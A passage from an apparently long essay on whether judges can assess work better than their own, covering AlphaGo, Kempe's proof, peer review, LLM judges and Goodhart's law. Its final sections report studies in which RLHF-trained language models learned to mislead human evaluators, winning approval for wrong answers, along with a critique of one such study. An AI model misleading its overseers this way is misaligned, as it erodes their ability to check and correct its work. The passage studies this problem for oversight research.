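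Three years later, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reported that another program, KataGo, would have exchanged one pair of moves first and then played the same move. This is better evidence that the move was good than the commentators' change of mind, because Go programs, like Manheim's chess engines, have proved their strength by winning games. It isn't fully independent, since KataGo also learned by playing against itself and could share some of AlphaGo's errors.

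Other strange moves in the match were harder to interpret. On move 167 of the second game, AlphaGo seemed to commentators to blunder by giving Lee a chance. But AlphaGo was designed to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20. Commentators who counted territory were using the wrong standard. In the fourth game, however, AlphaGo's reply to Lee's brilliant move was a mistake. In the fifth, Redmond thought move 48 looked like a similar mistake, while Google suggested it might have been creative and effective. After move 37, people had reason to give any odd move the benefit of the doubt, which reduces false rejections but makes false acceptances more likely.

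### Kempe's proof

Alfred Kempe's flawed proof that four colours are enough for any map convinced people at least as good at mathematics as he was. Kempe was a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge. His argument was short, and readers could follow every step.

Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours, and took the smallest of them. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If you remove that country, four colours are enough for the rest, because the map is now smaller. You then have to put the country back and find a colour for it.

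If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. If it has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it, you can start at the red neighbour and mark every country you can reach by passing only through red and blue ones. If you don't reach the blue neighbour, you can swap red and blue in all the marked countries, which turns the red neighbour blue and frees red. If you do reach the blue neighbour, the marked countries form a wall between the green and yellow neighbours. You can then swap green and yellow on the green neighbour's side, which frees green.

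The proof is correct up to this point. The error is in the case of five neighbours, where one colour appears twice and Kempe sometimes made two swaps. Either swap would work alone, but the first can break the chain of countries that the second relies on, and two bordering countries may both end up red. In 1890, Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens.

Some readers had checked the proof carefully. William Story, an editor of the journal that published it, added a note covering some special cases Kempe had neglected, but missed the serious error. Peter Guthrie Tait published a different proof in 1880, which also stood for eleven years before Julius Petersen found it was wrong.

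The readers wrongly accepted Kempe's proof, but the theorem is true, so anyone who believed it in 1885 because of him was right by luck. Those who thought his method was important were also right. Heawood used it to prove that five colours are enough, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on it in 1976 to prove that four are.

Heawood found the flaw by inspection, but other people could check it by making Kempe's swaps on his map and seeing what went wrong. Appel and Haken's proof was much harder to inspect. A computer had to go through 1,834 arrangements of countries, and people had to verify hundreds of pages by hand. For a thesis published in 1981, a student named Ulrich Schmidt read about 40% of the part done by hand and found a significant error. Appel and Haken corrected it, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier verified the theorem with a proof checker.

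### Lessons from AlphaZero

Judges can also improve with teaching. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess grandmasters some of what AlphaZero had learned. AlphaZero, a program also from DeepMind, had become stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

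To find something to teach, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred in a position with worse lines from the same search. They looked for patterns in the program's neural network that were stronger throughout the preferred line, and called these patterns concepts. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which ruled out 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped another 27.1% of the remainder because these didn't fit AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games.

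Four grandmasters took part. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, without labels or verbal explanations. They first tried to find the best move in about four positions per concept. Next they saw AlphaZero's move in each position and the moves it predicted would come next. Finally they tried new positions that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

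| Grandmaster | Correct before the lessons | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). In one of the first positions, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero put the bishop on a different square, where a pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence around Black's king and lets White sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

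The gains are encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lessons. Schut and colleagues note that the second set may have been easier, or that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If that error is meant to reflect variation between concepts, it is too low, because these counts imply at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the reported figures suggest.

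The players also had to find the moves, which should be harder than recognising them. In the final round, however, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Even after a lesson on the same concept, one grandmaster rejected the right move, a pawn advance, because the opponent could reply with a rook move and stay ahead in material. In AlphaZero's analysis, that reply left the rook badly placed.

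The study suggests that teaching can raise the level of work a person is able to judge, at least in chess. It doesn't show how far, because the researchers had discarded every concept that the weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn.

### When the answer key is wrong

In most tests of AI, people supply the correct answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from specialists who had already solved them. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. A program could mark the answers, which were mostly numbers that nobody could guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, solved 49 of the 50.

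The model's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the key. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists about these, the original solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. Once the specialists had corrected them, the model's answer was right in every case. As in Manheim's cancer-screening example, people's mistakes had counted against a system that was right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed faulty marking in other physics tests too.

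If a specialist redoes a long calculation and gets the model's number, that is strong evidence that the number is right, because two separate mistakes would rarely lead to the same answer. The evidence would be weaker if the specialist already knew which number to expect. Disagreement also prompted the second look, so this process wouldn't catch an error that a specialist and the model had both made. Such errors are possible because some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

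### The cases nobody hears about

When every judge rejects superior work and nothing later vindicates it, there is no record of the mistake. If Hardy had also sent Ramanujan's letter back, and Ramanujan had given up, Baker and Hobson would not be known for missing a genius.

This makes it hard to estimate from famous cases how often judges succeed. Suppose 100 people send superior work to experts, who recognise its quality in 20 cases. Ten of the other 80 people eventually prove the experts wrong, and the remaining 70 stay unknown. Historians will know of only 30 cases, including the 20 the experts got right, so they may conclude that experts recognise superior work two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is one-fifth.

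Famous cases can also make judges look worse than they are, because people enjoy stories about experts who laughed at a genius, and hardly anyone writes about the thousands of worthless letters that mathematicians rightly ignored. So Hardy's success shows that a judge can recognise work they couldn't have produced, but not how often this happens.

False acceptances go unrecorded too. The four colour problem was famous enough that people kept working on it after Kempe's proof. Most proofs get less attention, even when the author is well known. In 1998 a mathematician argued that the main result of an earlier paper co-written by Vladimir Voevodsky couldn't be true. Voevodsky, who went on to win a Fields Medal, didn't accept this until 2013. If nobody had rechecked the paper, the decision to approve it would still be counted as correct.

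The famous cases also come mostly from fields where something other than inspection could settle who was right. Mathematicians proved Ramanujan's formulas, Heawood produced a map, a later program analysed AlphaGo's move, and physicists redid their calculations. A minister in the 1970s may have recognised a brilliant plan for reducing unemployment, or rejected one, but historians would struggle to tell which.

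## Experiments that measure judges against the truth

Experiments can fill some of the gaps that famous cases leave, because researchers can choose the work beforehand, record every verdict and compare the verdicts with an answer they get some other way. Most of these experiments have used judges about as able as the producer or somewhat less able, and few have used clearly superhuman work.

### Two committees, the same papers

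At NeurIPS, the conference that Leike used as evidence, the judges are roughly as capable as the people whose papers they review. The organisers have twice sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the 2014 experiment, in which the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 repeat, in which they disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Leike cites this result as 77% agreement, which is better than chance. But when one committee accepted a paper in 2021, the other rejected it about half the time.

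The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One committee picked 29 for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random picks would have had about one in common. The numbers are small, and the committees also considered how many people a paper would interest. Still, finding superhuman work requires making distinctions at the top of the range, where these judges were least consistent.

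Some of the disagreement was harmless. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about the papers on which the committees had split. In 48% of the answers, the reviewers said that the paper could have gone either way. In another 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof or another serious flaw that the other had missed. Some authors also weakened the experiment by writing a careful reply only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper.

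Agreement doesn't show that the committees were right, so seven years later Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

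Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers identified poor papers well but good ones poorly. This fits the idea that judges can't distinguish quality above a certain level, but also the simpler explanation that one fatal flaw is easier to see than overall merit. However, citations measure influence, which isn't the same as quality. The accepted papers also all had fairly high scores, and a correlation usually looks weaker when the scores vary little.

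Reviewers also rated how confident they were in their own reviews. For accepted papers, this rating had a correlation of 0.25 with citations and predicted them better than the quality score did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations. If so, the confidence ratings reflected the clarity of the papers, although reviewers thought they were rating their own reviews.

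Two panels of raters can also each be consistent internally and still barely agree with each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five online workers had rated. Each online worker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers' ratings were clearly not random. But their average ratings hardly correlated with the experts'. The same AI judge therefore had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the workers. Making the judge 64 times larger greatly improved its agreement with the experts but not with the workers.

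The result comes from a single dataset, and the experts could see one another's scores before giving their final ratings. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. But the result is a problem for anyone who reports that a judge "agrees with humans" without saying which humans, because when the ground truth is a panel's opinion, a judge that rates as good against one panel could rate as useless against another.

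### Research ideas before and after the research

A proposal is harder to judge than a finished paper because nobody has tried the idea yet. Si and colleagues asked experts to rate research ideas without telling them whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The experts rated the AI ideas as more novel. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that such ideas were often less feasible.

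In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers tested whether the ideas that looked better led to better research. They recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from a language model. Reviewers then scored the results. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed:

| Quality | Change for AI ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
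|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone did the research, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 on average against 4.83 for the experts' ideas. Afterwards the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the experts' ideas 4.78. The AI ideas had clearly lost their lead, though the experts' new lead was too small to be statistically significant.

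Reviewers' ratings of the experts' ideas hardly changed, apart from the overall score, so they had mostly overrated the AI ideas rather than untested ideas in general. Like the economist who trusts a careful discussion of risks, they may have relied on signs of quality that mean less when a language model has written the proposal. Selection may also have contributed. The AI system started from 4,000 seed ideas per topic and ranked them in a tournament, so reviewers saw the ideas it ranked highest. Picking the top few from thousands by how good they look tends to favour ideas that look better than they are.

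The final scores were still reviewers' opinions, with the noise that the NeurIPS experiments found, although these reviewers had experimental results to consider. The study was small and its AI ideas came from models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about the ideas that current systems produce. But it shows that experts can be wrong about one producer's proposals while being roughly right about another's.

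Economists who read the unemployment plan are in the same position as the first reviewers. But we can't tell from the study how often the economists would miss a brilliant plan, because the study's AI ideas turned out no better than the experts'.

### AI judges on questions they can't answer

The novelty of an idea is partly a matter of opinion, so questions with definite answers give a cleaner test of a judge. With these questions, researchers can also find out whether the judge knows the answer.

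For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Six AI models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked the answers. Five of the models then served as judges. They had to pick the correct answer from a pair with one right and one wrong, or mark single answers as right or wrong.

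The researchers measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if a judge agrees no more than chance would produce and 1 if it always agrees. For a judge choosing between a right and a wrong answer, with no ties, a kappa of 0.30 means choosing correctly 65% of the time, and 0.83 means about 92%. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on pairs:

| What GPT-4o had besides the two answers | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
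|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's correct answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o judged well when it could answer the question itself and badly when it couldn't. Consulting its own answer made its judgments slightly better when that answer was right, but apparently worse when it was wrong, because it was then comparing other models' answers with a mistake. This is how, in the example based on Dorner and colleagues, a judge can reverse the order of two models that are better than it is.

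Giving the judge an expert's correct answer fixed most of the problem. This suggests that GPT-4o had struggled because it lacked the knowledge, not because the answers were especially hard to mark. With the experts' answers, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, could judge better than GPT-4o did without them.

A correct reference answer improved the judges' agreement with the experts, even when a model had written it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers after experts had confirmed them, and 0.69 with human-written answers. A subtly wrong reference lowered it to 0.21. Wrong references also occur outside experiments. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, which an AI model had written, and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned.

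The experts marked with the reference answers in front of them, which may have increased their agreement with judges who had the same answers. The researchers also left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict. Newer models would presumably answer many more of these questions correctly, and so judge answers to them better, but they would have the same problem with questions they still couldn't answer.

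More importantly, a judge who is given the correct answer is no longer judging by inspection. Giving judges the answer works only if somebody already knows it, and for superhuman work the producer may be the only one who does.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found a similar pattern with faults that the judge couldn't fix. They took good answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model damage each answer in four ways. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database became a command to delete every account. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then revised each damaged answer twice, once with a note explaining the fault and once without. In 574 cases, only the revision with the note removed the fault, so a good judge should have preferred it.

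Google's Gemini 3 Flash preferred the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault without a note, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the note. So a judge is likely to be weakest on the faults it would have left in its own work. Being unable to fix a fault may not be what makes a judge miss it, though, since a subtle fault is harder both to fix and to notice.

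The more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred Qwen's repaired answers about 81% of the time. When it judged revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, which is closer to it in ability, the rate fell to 55%, counting ties as failures. Yet a judge comparing an original answer with its damaged copy chose the original at least 96% of the time. The judge seems able to recognise the fault when it is almost the only difference, as it is between an original and its copy, but to overlook it when two revisions differ in many ways and the faulty one has better wording or layout.

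Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave another AI judge the explanation of each fault and had it decide whether a revision had removed the fault. Human annotators agreed well with this judge about the deliberately damaged answers (kappa 0.81), but much less about faults that users had pointed out in real conversations (kappa 0.24). The results from those conversations look even worse for the judges being tested, but are much less certain. The researchers had hoped to have people compare the revisions as well, but found this prohibitively difficult because the answers were so long and covered so many subjects.

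### Recognising the more capable model

These results suggest that weaker judges will assess superior work poorly. The best evidence that they can assess it well comes from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), in which AI judges had to identify the more capable of two models by reading how each solved a task.

The researchers wanted to address a limitation of benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that evaluators usually compare models on. Once several models get almost everything right, their scores no longer separate them, and writing harder tasks is slow and expensive. But evaluators still have transcripts, which record each model's reasoning, messages and tool use, and a better model may solve even an easy task in a better way.

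To find out, the researchers simulated the problem with models and benchmarks that already existed:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. Seven or eight models from one half-year served as references, and the aim was to estimate the ability of eight models from the next.
2. They divided the tasks in each field into easy ones, which the three strongest reference models had all solved, and harder ones.
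3. They used the results on the harder tasks to measure each model's ability, with a statistical method that allows for how difficult each task is. This was the ground truth, and the judges never saw it.
4. They gave a judge two transcripts of the same easy task, both with the correct answer, and asked which came from the more capable model. The judge saw each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever transcript came first.

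The judge was always one of the three strongest reference models, so it was often weaker than the models it judged. Since both answers were correct, it couldn't choose between them by correctness alone.

The researchers then had to turn these choices into an estimate of ability. They first had the judge compare reference models with one another. Because they knew how able those models were, they could work out how sharply the judge distinguished between them, using the relation

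log(wins ÷ losses) ≈ k × difference in ability

where a larger k means a sharper judge. Suppose k is 0.5. A model that is one unit more able than its opponent should then win about 62% of comparisons. If a new model also wins 62% of its comparisons with a reference model, the researchers can estimate that it is one unit more able than that model. The judge may pick the wrong transcript 38% of the time without spoiling the estimate, as long as it errs at the same rate for new models as for old ones. The final estimate combines the results from many opponents and benchmarks, and gives more weight to benchmarks on which the judge was more reliable.

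For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, these estimates had an average squared error of 0.26, which is a typical error of about half a unit on the ability scale. Assuming that every new model was as able as the average reference model would have given an average squared error of 1.37, a typical error of nearly 1.2 units.

| Field | Squared error when assuming average ability | Squared error with the judge |
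|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |

The judge's advantage was statistically clear only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through a task in many steps and use tools. Comparing transcripts in pairs was more accurate than other ways of using them. Asking a judge to score one transcript at a time from 1 to 10 gave a much larger error, 1.01. Predicting ability from countable features, such as length and how often the model expressed doubt, gave an error of 0.86, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding long transcripts.

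The most encouraging result is that the judge's error didn't grow in any of the four fields as the new models' ability rose above that of the best reference model, while the other methods became less accurate. A judge that couldn't recognize ability above a fixed level would have underrated the best new models most.

This is stronger evidence for inspection than Hardy's verdict on Ramanujan or the commentators' change of mind about move 37, because the researchers fixed the method in advance, counted failures as well as successes, and measured the truth independently of anyone's opinion of the transcripts. The method also worked on six closed models from leading companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the judge couldn't see any model's reasoning in that test. On coding tasks, its estimate for each of the six models was better than assuming average ability.

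### What the judge was recognising

The judges in this study saw only correct answers, and they recognised the abler producer, which is different from recognising the better answer. If an economist explains a simple tax calculation unusually well, a minister may reasonably conclude that the economist is good. That gives the minister some reason to trust the economist's unemployment plan, but the minister still hasn't judged the plan. In Goldman's terms, this is closer to evidence about an expert than to direct evidence about the expert's claims.

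The judge had also solved every task itself, since a task counted as easy only if the three strongest reference models had all solved it. The study therefore doesn't contradict *No Free Labels*, in which judges did well on questions they could answer. The researchers avoided having to judge superior work by giving the superior models easy tasks. This is a clever way to measure ability, but it doesn't show how well the same judges would do with harder tasks.

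One of the study's examples shows how little a correct verdict may depend on close reading. Two models answered a physics question about the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker one mostly relied on a standard result, while the stronger one derived it. The judge preferred the stronger model whichever answer came first, citing its rigorous derivation. But the derivation wrongly said that the squares of 1 and −1 add up to 1, rather than 2. The judge didn't mention this error. It had correctly inferred from the presence of a derivation that the model was more capable, without noticing the mistake.

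That may be a good way to compare models, because more capable models probably give fuller derivations on average. But a reader who must act on the unemployment plan has to decide whether to trust one particular derivation, and it would be a bad way to decide that.

The judge also needed to see how a model had worked. When the researchers hid the models' reasoning, the error in coding, science and cybersecurity became three to four times as large. Hiding the tools had a similar effect in cybersecurity. A finished policy plan usually comes with much less of this evidence, and a polished report may omit the false starts and checks that would help a judge.

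The capability gaps in the study were modest too. The researchers' overall estimates put no model in the two main periods more than about 0.9 units above the best reference model in any field. In mathematics, 0.9 units is less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The flat error is encouraging for a gap of half a year's progress, but applying it to a superintelligence would be a long extrapolation.

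The result was also weaker with even easier tasks. When the researchers kept only tasks that all the reference and new models had solved, the judge's squared error rose from 19% to 49% of the error from assuming average ability. In science, the judge did slightly worse than that assumption. Perhaps the most revealing transcripts came from tasks already difficult for some of the models.

### When better work is of a new kind

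The method failed badly in early 2025. The new models from that half-year included the study's first reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These reasoning models were much better at mathematics than the earlier models used as references.

Judges from late 2024 estimated the mathematical ability of three ordinary new models well, with a squared error of 0.24. For five reasoning models, the error was 6.20, and the judges underrated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Over the whole group, the researchers would have got slightly more accurate estimates by ignoring the judges and assuming that every model had average ability.

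Confusion over the unfamiliar reasoning can explain at most part of the judges' error. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the error fell only to 3.37, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that the relationship between how a model's transcripts look and how capable it is had changed. The judges' k came from comparisons among older models and was apparently wrong for the new ones. The calculation also pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of the reference models, which may have made a sudden jump in ability look smaller.

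The calibration couldn't have revealed the failure at the time, because none of the reference models were reasoning models. The judge could have passed every test on familiar models and still missed one of the largest advances of the period. The Go commentators who judged AlphaGo by counting territory had the same difficulty.

The failure also makes the flat error easier to interpret, because it shows that the judges did get worse when the gap between them and the models they assessed was large enough. The researchers estimated the scientific ability of models from early 2026 using older and older reference models, with judges from the same period as the references. The squared error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023.

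The researchers also kept the reference models fixed and used them to judge models from both before and after their time. The error was 0.14 for models one half-year away and 0.59 for models two half-years away. It was about the same for older models, which were mostly weaker, as for newer ones. This suggests that models were hard to assess mainly because they were unfamiliar, rather than because they were better than the judge, at least over a year or so. In practice, though, work by a vastly more capable model will usually be unfamiliar too.

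Giving the judge more evidence of the same kind didn't reliably improve its estimates, and in some cases they got worse as it read more transcripts, probably because it was repeating a systematic mistake. Averaging three judges usually gave about the same error as using one well-chosen judge. In mathematics in early 2025, averaging reduced the error from 3.97 to 2.75, which still left a large underestimate.

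The calibration also depends on already knowing how able some strong models are. Removing the strongest reference models did much more harm than removing the weakest. In mathematics and coding, evaluators can measure ability with tasks whose answers can be checked. Nobody has measured how well any set of AI models writes five-year employment plans. Transcripts from coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from mathematics and science did, so perhaps evaluators could estimate a model's skill at economics from its programming. But they would need measured results in economics to test whether that works.

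### Combining the results

Judges in these experiments tended to do well if they could do the task themselves and had learned to read similar work. The transcript judges could assess models somewhat more capable than themselves because the tasks were within their own reach. So the gap in general ability between producer and judge may matter less than whether the particular piece of work is beyond the judge.

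People who can do a task may still judge it unreliably. NeurIPS reviewers write papers like those they review, yet they couldn't agree on the best ones or predict which accepted papers would be influential, perhaps partly because there was no definite answer to find. People who judge policy plans will often have two disadvantages, since they may not understand the plan and may also disagree about what a good one would achieve.

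The errors also went in both directions, with reviewers rating AI research ideas too highly and AI judges rating the first reasoning models far too low. So nobody can correct for a judge's weakness by always marking AI work down or always giving it the benefit of the doubt. A minister who had read only the study of research ideas might discount every AI proposal, and would then be likely to miss a real advance.

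None of these experiments asked people to judge individual pieces of work that were known to be superhuman. Mathematicians could now run such an experiment by taking long AI proofs that a computer has verified, making copies with one false step, and asking experts to tell the sound proofs from the damaged ones without using a proof checker. The results would show how often experts accept damaged proofs and reject sound ones when they couldn't have produced the work themselves. But the experiment would only test mathematicians looking for errors in proofs, and economists choosing between two excellent unemployment plans have a different and probably harder job.

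## Work that looks superior and is not

If a minister asks an AI system for one unemployment plan, the plan may look better or worse than it is. If the minister asks for 10,000 plans and adopts the best-looking one, this favors plans that look better than they are. Training a system on people's approval can have a stronger effect, because it changes what the system produces.

### The best-looking of many

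Suppose that the quality of the plans follows a bell curve, that the impression they make on an economist does too, and that the two have a correlation, ρ, of 0.5. In standard deviations from the average,

expected quality = ρ × impression

The best-looking of 100 plans will look about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but will really be only about 1.25 above.

| Plans the economist reads | How good the winner looks | How good it is, on average | Chance that it is in the top 2.3% of plans | Chance that it is as good as it looks |
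|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 20% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.9 | 47% | 1% |

Reading more plans helps, because the winner really is better. But the overestimate also grows, from about 1.25 to 1.9, so a minister who wants to know how good the plan is should trust its apparent quality less the more plans it was chosen from. An economist who knew ρ could correct for this by halving every impression, but working out ρ would require knowing the true quality of some of the plans.

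Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, connects this effect with the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. He calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate, facing nine others who make random errors, wins only about once in 500 auctions, because all nine must guess too low. By the same arithmetic, if ten plans are equally good and only one looks exactly as good as it is, that one will almost never look best.

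Selecting the work that scores best can cause large overestimates of its quality, even if nobody is trying to impress anyone. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang then scored the final version on 600 other questions. When the test set had 16 questions, the final version's score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points too high. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points too high. The program used a test instead of a reader's judgment, but choosing winners by any noisy measure has this effect.

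### When more choice makes the result worse

In the example with the economist, errors followed a bell curve, so very large ones were extremely rare. Suppose instead that the economist judges almost every plan perfectly, but one plan in 1,000, good or bad, has a quirk that makes it look 10 standard deviations better than it is. The best-looking of 100 plans will really be about 2.3 standard deviations above average, because usually none of them has the quirk. Among 10,000 plans, about ten will have it. One of those ten will look best but will really be only about 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the economist chooses a worse plan from the larger set.

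With a million plans the result improves again, to about 3.2, because the economist is now choosing among roughly 1,000 plans that all have the quirk. If there is always a rarer quirk with a bigger effect, the result may never improve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves something similar for heavy-tailed errors, whose chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If such errors are independent of quality and their tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, raising the bar for acceptance far enough leaves work that is no better on average than work chosen at random. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, raising the bar keeps raising the average quality of the accepted work.

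These are cases of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure higher stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper finds only a very mild version of the law when the measure's errors follow a bell curve. But if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality has, the correlation between measure and quality can turn negative among the top scorers. The paper roughly calculates that even when a judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.99 with quality, selecting more narrowly than the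 top 14% may do harm.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are AI models trained to predict what people will prefer, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about whether real judges make heavy-tailed errors, but the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and they think future reward models could have heavier tails. Nobody knows whether economists make heavy-tailed errors when they read policy plans. Finding out would require knowing the true quality of the few plans that impressed them most.

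### Training on approval

Reward models are commonly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, the reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers then train the original model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. Someone selecting work can only choose from what exists, but training makes highly rated work more common, including work that judges overrate. The value of ρ from before training may therefore be wrong afterwards.

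Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this could mislead people even if nobody intended it to. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with access to the passage had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

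Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For programming, their automatic substitute for human approval was whether the program passed the two simplest tests.

| Task | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After | Verdicts that were wrong, before training | After |
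|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the first reading experiment, people gave more wrong verdicts than they would have by tossing a coin. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program worked, so the ρ of 0.5 in the example isn't unusually low.

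The models are now very old, and the experiment had a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the passages at all. A model trained this way could still learn to sound right even though it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

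Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward, using a newer model, the full passages and a few other changes. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't run the human evaluation again or repeat the other two experiments, so we don't know how often people would have accepted the new model's wrong answers. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt how much of it the original study measured. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was a realistic part of the design.

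The critique makes the study weak evidence about ordinary training, in which a developer would try to give both models the text they need. But the same problem may make the study more relevant to superhuman work. A reward model that hasn't seen the passage, like an economist who doesn't know how employers behave, can reward a good argument but can't tell whether it is true.

### What later studies found

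Other researchers have since found approval rising while accuracy falls. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), for example, tested an AI assistant before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%, but misleading language also became more common.

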